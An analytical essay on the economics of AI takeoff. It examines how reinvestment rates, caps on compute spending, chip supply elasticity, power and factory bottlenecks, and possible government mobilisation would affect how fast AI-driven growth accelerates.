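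Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Without wear, a saving rate of 20% would then be enough for 30% growth, their threshold for "explosive" growth. With wear at 30% a year, the rate would have to be 40%. If AI needed ten times as much computation, people would have to save their entire income even without wear.

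The $15,000 is also too low for this equation, because it is roughly the cost of one year of an AI worker's labour rather than the cost of a worker that lasts. On the paper's figures, buying enough chips for one worker and powering them for three years costs about $38,000, which raises the required saving rate from 20% to 38% before accounting for wear. This correction mostly delays the result rather than overturning it, because the paper projects that the price of computation will halve every 2.5 years, which would close the gap in a little over three years.

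For growth to keep accelerating, research has to be part of the loop too. More output pays for more research, which makes every AI worker and machine more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates if

return to research + returns to scale > 1

The return to research measures how strongly productivity responds to sustained growth in research. Earlier work on the American economy puts it at 0.32. If doubling all labour and capital doubles output, returns to scale equal 1, and the two returns sum to 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the inputs raised output by a little more than 60%. The return to research alone is well below the threshold of 1, so the result depends on savers being able to accumulate labour.

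### How much do delays matter?

In the equation, money turns into AI workers immediately. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu instead let actual investment catch up gradually with desired investment. They conclude that delays have little effect unless they are much longer than 18 months. In one example, growth falls to 62% of what it would have been without the delay.

Their formula can be rearranged to show how fast the economy would have to grow without delays in order to reach a growth rate g with them:

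growth needed without delay = g + g² × delay in years

To grow 30% a year with a three-year delay, an economy must be able to grow 57% a year without one. An economy that could grow 30% a year without a delay would grow only 22% with an 18-month delay and 19% with a three-year delay. Both rates are very fast by ordinary standards but below the paper's threshold for explosive growth. Since Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of a few years are most likely, the effect is larger than their summary suggests. Because of the squared term, delays also reduce fast growth more than slow growth.

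### Factories, robots and electricity

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could copy its physical equipment once machines do all the work. Binder uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. For example, they show how much steel and electricity it takes to make machinery, and how much machinery it takes to make steel.

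The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), first assumes that people reinvest all output. With present-day production methods, output then doubles every nine to about 14 months. This range allows for construction delays and worse ores. Without those allowances, the paper's estimates are similar to others that assume full automation, including those in Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 study of an industrial explosion. If people reinvest half of output, Binder estimates that output doubles every 20 months.

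The present economy can't start growing at that rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift toward making machines industry by industry, keeping consumption at or above today's level. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. The table shows how many years electricity output takes to double if factories run around the clock.

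| Highest saving rate allowed | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Raising the saving rate from 30% to 50% brings the doubling forward by about a year, while removing a one-year delay brings it forward by about three years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because industry can't build machinery any faster.

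In a simpler calculation in Part 2, investors set up an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The economy's output doubles in about five years if they give the sector 13% of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they give it 0.1%. Cutting outside investment 130-fold little more than doubles the wait because the sector soon produces far more equipment than outsiders supply. This result requires machines that can already do all the work of making more machines. Until they can, outside investment has a much larger effect.

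Robot production is far from meeting that condition. It doubles about every three years, averaged across all kinds of robot, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. A shortage of high-precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. Part 2 has more than 20 million robots in use after about four years, but building that many at that limit would take 40 years. In response, Part 2 cites Epoch AI's view that 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year is also plausible by 2030 if demand surges. Much of the difference depends on how quickly manufacturers can build new factories.

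### Paying for faster AI research

In other models, the money goes into AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this process would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if inputs from outside the process stop growing.

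Their richest model includes economic loops, in which better AI raises output and higher output pays for more compute and data. They assume that purchases of both rise by 1% whenever output rises by 1%. The loop through training compute can then sustain an acceleration by itself only if 1% more training compute leads to more than 1% more output.

Current expectations for the wider economy are far below that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If training compute grows 5x a year, it will grow 125-fold over those three years. Even if all of the extra output came from the extra compute, 1% more compute would raise output by about 0.002%. The loop could be far stronger inside one AI company, whose revenue can multiply while world output barely changes. However, Cunningham and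 colleagues note that most of these companies' spending depends on investors' expectations rather than on revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out when they put numbers into their model, because they expect these loops to be slower than AI's direct help with research. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Each extra point would have to make AI research 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration, and they estimate that each point has recently added at most about 9%. If economic loops supplied a fifth of the necessary feedback, the requirement would fall to about 12% per point.

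Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* rates loops that need physical investment as more likely to sustain accelerating progress. It gives an 80% chance that producing more chips could do so by itself, against 65% for improving chip technology and 50% for improving software. These percentages are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. They don't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' choice, because chip factories are slow to build, so the loop through chip production can be the most likely to accelerate and still be the last to do so.

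The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. But *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists in World Commerce Review, warns that the explosion could take many decades if the combined feedback is only just strong enough to cause it. Small errors in estimating the feedback therefore lead to very large errors in the predicted date.

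### Which investment rule matters, and when?

These models make very different assumptions about how much people reinvest.

| Model | What the money buys | How much people reinvest |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers and other capital | A fixed share of output |
| Full Takeoff Model | Compute and research | A share that rises faster after wake-up, up to a cap |
| *GATE* | Compute, research and other capital | Whatever share gives households the most welfare |
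| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* | Everything an automated economy needs | All output, or the share a household would choose |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* | The same, starting from today's economy | All output above today's consumption, or a limited share |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute and data | An amount that grows in proportion to output |

Early in a takeoff, the feedback loop from AI's output to compute spending is very weak if the share of world output spent on compute stays fixed. At Davidson's wake-up threshold, AI could add $3 trillion a year to world output. If the world keeps spending 1% of output on AI compute, that $3 trillion adds only $30 billion to a budget of roughly $1 trillion. Raising the share from 1% to 2% would double the budget. Models of this period therefore depend mainly on what makes the share rise, either a wake-up or a planner who can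 see the returns.

After full automation, growth in output matters much more. If output doubles every two years, spending on compute also doubles every two years, even if its share of output stays constant. The Full Takeoff Model includes this effect because it caps spending at a percentage of the economy, which AI is enlarging. A model with a fixed dollar budget leaves the effect out.

### Falling prices

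AI could make the work it does so cheap that its owners have less money to reinvest. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and supplies ten times as much of each, while the supply of the other half stays the same, and people can't easily replace one kind of task with another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output then rises by 82%, but the price of the automated work falls by 97%, so the total paid for it falls by two thirds.

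Assuming a fixed saving rate hides this problem. The world has 82% more output to save from, but most of the gain goes to the people and companies doing the tasks that AI can't do. They would have little reason to buy more AI for tasks that are already cheap. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls a related effect "endogenous dampening", in which each additional AI worker adds less to output than the one before.

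Its authors reply that AI can keep taking over new tasks, each of which gives AI workers something valuable to do. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, with the same elasticity, output would rise 100-fold if AI did 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities and people moved to the rest. But doing unlimited quantities of work would take enormous amounts of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

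GATE includes bottlenecks of this kind, and Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little the bottlenecks slowed growth. Even with GATE's settings for uncertainty and research spillovers switched on, and displaced workers unable to move to other tasks, the simulated economy was growing 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. But GATE's planner invests on behalf of everyone, so falling prices can't leave it short of money. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a loop funded by AI companies' revenue than to one funded by all the world's savings.

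### Would the owners rather consume?

A reader of Part 1 asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy grew so fast. Nobody has to buy that many cars if factory owners want more factories instead. But the owners would have to prefer more factories to a higher standard of living now, and at present people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces.

The formula behind GATE's discount rate suggests that many would. Rearranged, it gives the growth rate that a household chooses if it can reinvest at a steady return:

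growth rate = (highest possible growth rate − β) / η

As in GATE, β is the household's impatience and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value. Part 1's highest growth rate, after delays and other costs, is 59% a year with factories at emergency output. With GATE's values for β and η, the household chooses growth of 37% a year and reinvests 63% of output. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would put the reinvested share between 92% and 46%. All three shares are far above today's saving rate. The formula assumes that owners trust that they can keep the returns. Fear of war, expropriation or human extinction would act like a higher β and lower all three shares.

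Rivalry between countries could push saving up. Part 1 describes two countries of equal size that could each grow 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI could concentrate income among people who save a lot, but that people who expect to be rich may save less. It's uncertain whether saving would rise or fall overall, but the loop doesn't require an unusually high saving rate. In Part 2, electricity output doubles in under six years even when people consume 80% of GDP, if construction causes no delay.

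### Inputs that money can't quickly buy

Erdil and Besiroglu assume a fixed cost per AI worker, so they leave out price increases when suppliers can't keep up with spending. They do consider limits on land and energy, and find that output could grow about 100-fold even without more efficient use of either. At 30% growth a year, that would take almost 18 years. This estimate counters the claim that the Earth is too small for explosive growth, but it is little evidence of whether builders could develop the land and energy quickly enough.

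Binder's tables suggest that minerals would cause few problems, since mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

Advanced chips are a more serious difficulty for a loop based on compute. A reader commenting on Part 1 suggested that they would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied them in detail and that his tables could hide the bottleneck inside a larger industry. A small cost share is weak reassurance, because a factory that needs a chip nobody can supply can't run, however little the chip normally costs.

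### When compute is no longer the best purchase

Even if owners reinvest most of AI's output, they may put little of it into compute. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's tables makes mainly machinery, metals, buildings and energy. A data centre server, with its share of the building and power equipment, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers, or $3,300 per worker. At that price, enough compute to replace the world's 3.5 billion workers would cost about $11 trillion, less than a tenth of one year's output. Physical work would also require robots, which would cost roughly $7,500 per worker replaced.

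The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because Part 1 uses the same rough figure for the brain's computation as Erdil and Besiroglu. Plausible figures span four orders of magnitude. If compute were 100 times as expensive, replacing the workforce would cost $1,100 trillion, and compute would absorb most investment for years. AI companies might also keep buying compute after AI could do every human job, to train more capable systems or run more experiments. Without that extra demand, the share of output spent on compute could rise while AI workers were expensive and fall once they became cheap, even as the economy reinvested more than ever.

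## How large a share of output could go to compute?

If the share of output spent on compute rises during takeoff, a modeller has to decide where it stops. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM) caps yearly spending on AI compute at 10% of world output, and caps any one training run at 10% of that compute. One run can therefore cost at most 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion if the world produces $120 trillion a year.

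### Where the caps come from

Davidson bases the 10% on wages. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he puts wages at about 60% of GDP and reasons that once AI does the work of human brains, people might pay a similar share to rent the chips it runs on. He then cuts the 60% to 10% because running AI involves costs other than chips, and because the world may pay less for AI's work than it now pays for human work, since output also depends on things that thinking can't supply.

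The FTM itself supports the second reason. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold without more machines and buildings. Machines would then be scarce relative to thinking, so much of the income would go to their owners. But neither reason implies a cut to exactly 10%.

Spending also depends on the price of computation. In 2023 Davidson estimated that it cost about $10 an hour to run as much computation as a human brain performs. At that price, replacing 3.5 billion workers for 2,000 hours a year each would have cost $70 trillion, more than the $50 trillion they earn, so firms would not have done it. At a tenth of the price it would cost $7 trillion, or about 6% of world output. Wages therefore limit what firms would pay to replace existing work, but firms could pay far less.

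There is also a mismatch between the argument, which is about renting chips, and the cap, which limits yearly purchases. If chips wear out at a rate d, their owners require a return r, and the value of the stock grows at a rate g, then

purchases / rent = (g + d) / (r + d)

With depreciation of 30%, a return of 10% and growth of 22%, spending on new compute is 1.3 times the rent on existing compute. With growth of 54%, it is 2.1 times the rent. A cap on compute spending derived from rent is therefore too low while AI is expanding quickly, as long as investors will cover the difference.

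The FTM separately caps hardware research at 1% of world output. When Davidson wrote, the semiconductor industry was spending about $70 billion a year on research, or less than 0.1% of world output. Even at 17% annual growth, the rate he expects after wake-up, the budget would take about 15 years to reach the cap.

Bio Anchors caps spending on the largest run at 1% of the largest national economy. This is about 0.25% of world output, a quarter of Davidson's figure, and the difference amounts to 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. Davidson defends the higher figure by pointing out that AI would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time of the run. Cotra based her cap on government projects in ordinary economies, so the two caps apply to different circumstances.

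GATE has no fixed cap. Its steep adjustment costs limit how fast compute can grow, but its planner can spend any share of output.

### Do the caps bind before full automation?

In Davidson's simulations, AI can usually do every cognitive task before spending reaches either the 10% cap or the 1% cap on a single run. With his best guesses, full automation comes about seven years after wake-up. A share that grows 22% a year rises 4.7-fold in that time, so a share that started at 1% would end below 5%. The exact cap matters mainly in slower simulations, where AI needs much more compute.

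The FTM's cap had little effect on Davidson's original results, but recent spending growth makes it more relevant. Spending by the five largest American cloud companies has grown 54% a year since 2023. If all AI spending grew at that rate from 1% of world output, and the world economy grew 4% a year, the share would reach 10% in 4.6 years. That would be in 2031, well before the end of a seven-year path to full automation. Updating the FTM with the boom's spending growth is therefore a reason to reconsider its cap as well.

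### Past investment booms

No private investment boom in American history has come close to 10% of output. Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper compares the projected AI buildout with five earlier booms, and its figures changed considerably between drafts. The earlier figures in the table come from his March draft, and the later ones from an October interview with him, reproduced by 许.

| Boom | Average share of US GDP, autumn 2026 | March 2026 draft |
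|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Railways | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Highways | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Canals | 0.7% | not included |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Railways rank first among the earlier booms in both versions, but the order of the smaller booms means little because the figure for electrification fell by more than half between the two versions. Van Nieuwerburgh said he had assembled the historical figures on different bases and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Ahamed, who has written a history of the 1870s railway boom, gives a similar range for it of 2% to 3% of GDP in *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026).

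The comparison also depends on what counts as AI investment. Epoch AI estimates American data-centre investment by adding up spending on construction, networking equipment and only the part of computer spending above its earlier trend. This avoids counting computers that people would have bought anyway.

The AI figure is also a projection, while the others measure actual spending. Van Nieuwerburgh's central case already assumes that developers never complete 227 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, about 43% of the total. Faster economic growth would lower the share slightly. He said in an interview that it would still be about 3% if AI raised real growth to 4% a year.

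The highest years matter more than the average for setting a ceiling. Railway investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years, so the economy has briefly supported a larger share than the projected average for AI. Governments have taken far larger shares in wartime.

These figures are shares of American output, while Davidson's cap is a share of world output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world total, so 3.63% of its GDP is about 0.9% of world output. Spending would have to be 11 times as high to reach the cap. Even if every country invested at the American rate, world spending would be little more than a third of the cap.

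The case for a 10% cap therefore has to depend on how AI differs from railways. At the start of takeoff, AI could add about $10 trillion to a $100 trillion world economy. The world could then spend 10% of its output, or $11 trillion, on compute and still have $99 trillion for everything else, almost as much as before. At the wake-up threshold, where AI could add only $3 trillion, spending 10% on compute would leave less than $93 trillion. People would have to cut other spending by more than 7%, mostly for future returns. A single 10% cap throughout is therefore probably too high at the wake-up threshold, even if it is reasonable later.

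Earning a return on the investment is also harder than affording it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI industry will need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to give investors the return they expect (reported by Reuters and quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout*, 2026). Revenue would have to grow roughly 80% a year from what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now to reach that. If the required revenue rises in proportion to investment, spending 10% of world output for the same length of time would require about $40 trillion in annual revenue. That is four times what AI could add to output at the start of takeoff, and most of what the world now pays in wages. Private investors who expect a normal return would probably invest 10% of world output only late in takeoff, if at all.

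### Factories, memory and power

Spending can also grow faster than the supply of what it buys. An AI data centre needs processors, memory, advanced packaging, a suitable building and a lot of electricity, and suppliers can't expand all of these at the same speed.

Chip factories take two to five years to build, so one ordered at the end of 2026 will start producing chips between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. Until then, AI chip production can grow only by taking over production lines from other chips. If AI chips already fill 40% of TSMC's most advanced lines after 2027, as Dean expects, that share can grow at most 2.5-fold.

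Suppliers of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory had planned to expand by about 1.6x a year, but the five cloud companies' spending is growing 1.9x in 2026. Some of the extra money will go to higher prices unless suppliers expand faster than planned or the companies spend it on other things.

In many places, electricity takes longest to arrange. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that obtaining grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years, and that power is often a tighter constraint than land or network connections. Companies can't easily avoid the wait by converting old data centres. A traditional rack of servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while an AI rack can use well over 100 and often needs liquid cooling, so many existing buildings would have to be extensively refitted.

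The United States has about 57 GW of data-centre capacity, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects builders to add 183 GW in seven years. The new data centres would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. Total capacity would grow about fourfold, a continuous rate of 21% a year, close to the 22% that Davidson expected for chip production after wake-up. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 57 GW includes data centres that do no AI work and better chips get more computation from each watt. But it suggests that about 20% a year is a reasonable guess for physical expansion once companies have to build new infrastructure and can no longer take capacity from other uses.

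Power equipment and grid connections make up only about 5% of the cost of an AI campus, but delays in getting them can hold up the rest. Leaving the computing equipment of a 1 GW campus idle for a year costs its owner about $7.4 billion, nearly four times the price of the power infrastructure. A developer who had already bought the chips would therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price to get power a year sooner. As a result, some power shortages will raise costs instead of causing delays. Paying more helps much less when the developer is waiting for a permit or a transmission line.

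Delays also mean that a year's new compute comes from earlier spending. If money takes a year to become working data centres and spending grows 1.7x a year, a model that converts dollars into compute immediately will overstate each year's new compute by 70%.

### Paying more for the same chips

When supply can't keep up with demand, buyers bid up prices. Suppose companies buy 2 million AI chips at $25,000 each, for a total of $50 billion. The next year they double their budget to $100 billion, but factories can make only 3 million chips of the same kind. The price rises to about $33,000 per chip, so twice the spending buys only 1.5 times as much compute.

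A model that used the old price would count 4 million chips, a third too many. If this happened three years in a row, yearly spending would grow 8x but yearly compute purchases only 3.4x, so the model would overstate those purchases by a factor of 2.4.

The size of the error depends on how strongly supply responds to price. If a 1% higher price brings forth ε% more chips, then

compute bought = constant × spending^(ε/(1 + ε))

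Economists call ε the elasticity of supply. The table leaves out improvements in the chips themselves.

| Elasticity of supply | Compute after spending doubles | Price of a chip | Compute gained from a tenfold rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.6x | 0.33 OOMs |
| 1 | 1.4x | 1.4x | 0.5 OOMs |
| 3 | 1.7x | 1.2x | 0.75 OOMs |
| Unlimited | 2x | 1x | 1 OOM |

Raising the spending share from 1% to 10% increases compute by a full order of magnitude only if chip prices stay the same. With a supply elasticity of 1, it increases compute by half an order of magnitude. GATE's formula gives an even smaller increase, equivalent to an elasticity of about a third for very large purchases.

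So far, better chips have outweighed any price increases, although computation per dollar improved only slowly until mid-2024. That may have been because of a shortage, or because buyers were waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. There are more signs of upward pressure on prices in 2026. If higher memory costs absorbed all of the $20 billion that Amazon added to its $200 billion budget, each dollar bought 9% less than the company had planned.

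Slashdot cites a Wall Street Journal report that the AI buildout is raising prices outside the chip market, including those of labour, electricity and commercial property, and reducing home construction. 许 reports that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes the cost of each megawatt of AI capacity will rise 4% a year. At that rate, a megawatt would cost about 32% more in 2032 than in 2025, though the chips it powered would do more computation.

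Higher prices lead suppliers to build more factories, so supply responds more over five years than over one. In an ordinary boom, the overstatement would shrink as the new factories opened, but in a takeoff, budgets could keep growing faster than factory capacity, keeping prices high for years.

The FTM avoids part of this problem because Davidson's 22% is an estimate of how fast the number of chips can grow. Replacing it with the growth of actual spending would reintroduce the error. The problem affects the 10% cap either way. Davidson justifies the cap as a share of output, measured in money, but the model compares it with a count of chips at constant prices. If demand doubled the price of a chip, the world would already be spending 10% of its output when the model put the share at 5%. In his full report, Davidson acknowledges that demand could push chip prices back up once AI is adding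 trillions of dollars to the economy, but he hadn't analysed the size of the effect.

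## How much would governments spend if they mobilised?

A private buyer pays inflated prices for chips only if it expects customers to cover the cost eventually. A government that fears losing a war, or falling behind a rival, can pay without expecting any return, so it could spend heavily before AI earned much. A takeoff model that allows for this also needs a trigger for spending that depends on perceived threats instead of profits or AI's abilities.

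### What past mobilisations cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon programme are the American projects that people cite most often. Each took 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year of funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Mobilising for the Second World War took far more. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that US government purchases rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945.

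| Effort | Peak yearly share of US GDP | Same share of the 2026 US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $125 billion |
| Apollo | 0.4% | $125 billion |
| All of NASA, 1966 | about 0.6% | about $190 billion |
| Military aircraft, Second World War | 10% of pre-war GDP | $3.1 trillion |
| All government purchases, 1945 | 44% | $13.6 trillion |

The wartime rise of 35 percentage points would be worth about $11 trillion a year today, or 9% of world output. A country that mobilised as it did in 1945 and spent the whole increase on AI compute could almost reach Davidson's 10% cap by itself.

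Published figures for these projects often differ because some add up several years of spending. Cotra's figure for the Manhattan Project, 1.7% of a year's GDP, covers five years and averages 0.34% a year, just under the peak of 0.4%. In 2008 dollars, Apollo cost $98 billion and the Manhattan Project $22 billion, but Apollo lasted 14 years and drew on a much larger economy, so both peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Takeoff models use yearly spending shares, so the peak year is the right comparison.

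Cotra's figure for Apollo is harder to explain. She puts the program's four most expensive years at a total of 3.6% of a year's GDP. That averages 0.9% a year, and an average can't be higher than the peak. Counting all of NASA's spending doesn't explain the figure. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so the whole agency spent about 0.6% of GDP.

Funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the energy research that followed the 1970s oil crises rose quickly and then fell quickly. Spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, and most of the programmes shrank through the 1980s after oil prices fell. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government itself wanted the bomb and the moon landing, while new energy technology had to win private customers. A model that raises spending to a cap and holds it there doesn't describe any of these projects.

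### New money or pooled chips?

A national AI project can raise the share of output spent on AI compute by buying more chips. It can also give one developer the chips that the country already has, which raises only the fraction of AI compute that can go into the largest training run.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted both in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project would build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. He compared this sudden change to the covid-19 pandemic, when Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks. But much of that money went to households and businesses, and the government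 could send it without waiting for new chip factories.

These sums are less extreme when compared with private spending. A trillion-dollar cluster built over two years would cost $500 billion a year, or 1.6% of US GDP. That is four times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, but less than the $777 billion that the five largest cloud companies are spending in 2026. If "trillions" meant $3 trillion over three years, the government would spend $1 trillion a year, roughly what analysts expect those companies to spend in 2027.

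Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was close. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annual revenue rate of $108 billion in autumn 2026. His deadline for the government project hasn't passed, but Congress is not close to appropriating trillions of dollars.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), governments mobilise by pooling existing compute. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in the scenario and brings almost half of it under one national effort in 2026. By August 2027 the effort uses nearly all of it, which doubles its share without new purchases. American officials draw up a contingency plan to seize the data centres of trailing companies and give them to the leading company, whose share of world compute would rise from 20% to 50%.

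That transfer would multiply the leader's compute by 2.5, or 0.4 OOMs. Its compute is already growing 3.4x a year, so the plan would save

ln(2.5)/ln(3.4) = 0.75 years

or about nine months. With Dean's forecast of 100 million H100 equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, the leader would gain the equivalent of 30 million chips. At his price of $15,000 each, they would be worth $450 billion.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that an American project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used. They assume a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, based on their estimate that NASA took 0.8% of GDP at its peak. Their calculation is:

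0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29

The first term is the share of the money that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with computation per dollar improving 1.3x a year. A dollar buys hardware that performs 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, and the final factor of two comes from using lower-precision numbers.

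Berg and Ho also make a second estimate, starting from the 27 million H100 equivalents they expect the United States to have. They get 3 × 10^29 operations, but with the efficiency and precision from their first calculation, the answer should be about 1.9 × 10^29, which is closer to their headline figure.

Almost none of this speed-up requires new money. Berg and Ho projected that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway. They think concentrating those chips would by itself give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute and save about a year. The rest of their two-year estimate has to come mainly from devoting an unusually large part of that compute to one training run.

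Two years is probably an overestimate of the project's lead. The planned run is 500 times as large as xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. If training runs grow 4x to 5x a year, companies would reach that size between the end of 2028 and the summer of 2029 without any national project. The project would therefore be 12 to 19 months ahead.

Such a run would exceed the Full Takeoff Model's limit on the share of the world's yearly computation that a single run can use. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Using all of it for 100 days would take about a fifth of the world's computation for the year, twice the model's limit.

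### What governments have committed

Actual public commitments are tiny by comparison. The Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy, aims to speed up science with AI, and its supporters compare it to the Manhattan Project. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have added $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to models.

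Congress has been reluctant to provide more. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Even if agencies spent the full $5 billion in one year, they would spend less than the five cloud companies do in two and a half days. The $5 billion would be 0.016% of US GDP, a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

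The Chinese government funds a larger share of AI investment than the American government does, but China invests less in total. Bank of America analysts estimated in June 2025 that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI that year, including about $56 billion from the government. The five American companies spent $416 billion in the same year. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion over several years, only €50 billion of it public money.

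Gulf governments invest mainly through sovereign wealth funds and state-backed companies. In May 2025, Abu Dhabi announced a 5-gigawatt campus that would cost about $205 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's American prices. These investors generally want a return, so their spending should respond to expected profits much as private spending does.

Governments supply at most a third of the world's spending on AI data centres, and probably far less. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect companies and governments together to spend almost $1 trillion in 2026, with $670 billion coming from the largest American technology companies. Other companies account for much of the rest.

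### Would mobilisation speed up takeoff?

The best reason to think so is that a government could pool compute that is now split among companies. A project that took over all the AI compute owned by the five cloud companies, which is 71% of the world's total by Epoch AI's count, would have roughly five to seven times as much as OpenAI uses. The compute used in training runs has recently grown by about that factor each year.

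But a country can pool its chips only once. After that, the project's compute can grow only as fast as the national stock, which has been growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Pooling would also take the chips away from their current users. At their current rate of sales, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose about $30 billion in revenue if they couldn't serve customers for 100 days, and other users of the same data centres would lose money too.

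Governments can also get data centres built faster. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, and officials invoked it more than 100 times during the covid-19 pandemic. Berg and Ho think the government could use it to obtain generators and requisition electricity from existing plants. They estimate that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that developers had recently planned to install in 2027. But the 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts at Dean's figure of 550 watts each, which would probably make the task harder.

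Cheap borrowing reduces a government's costs only modestly, because chips wear out quickly whatever the interest rate. The 1-gigawatt campus that costs $9.5 billion a year at a required return of 10% would cost $7.6 billion at 3%, which is about what the US government pays above inflation. That is a saving of a fifth. A government's larger advantage is that it can keep paying when revenue falls short and private lenders withdraw.

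Extra public money would make little difference unless there were far more of it than in past projects. The Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP would be $125 billion today. Adding that to the roughly $1 trillion the world is spending in 2026 would buy 0.05 OOMs more compute at constant prices, or less than a month of growth in training runs. Doubling the world total would take another $1 trillion, about 3.2% of US GDP. Spending on the scale of wartime aircraft would quadruple the total. But if chip supply responded to prices with an elasticity of 1, quadrupling spending would only double the compute it bought.

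Aircraft production in the Second World War gives some reason to expect more from the factories. In 1940, President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes during the war, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets calculated that American industry lacked the capacity to build them. American industry built about 100,000 in 1944 alone.

Ilzetzki used monthly records from individual production lines to study how demand affected productivity. More productive plants may have won more orders, so he looked at changes in demand caused by military strategy, such as a decision to buy more bombers and fewer fighters. He found that a 1% rise in demand increased a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. Plants already near full capacity improved the most, by adopting production-line methods, subcontracting work and reducing absenteeism.

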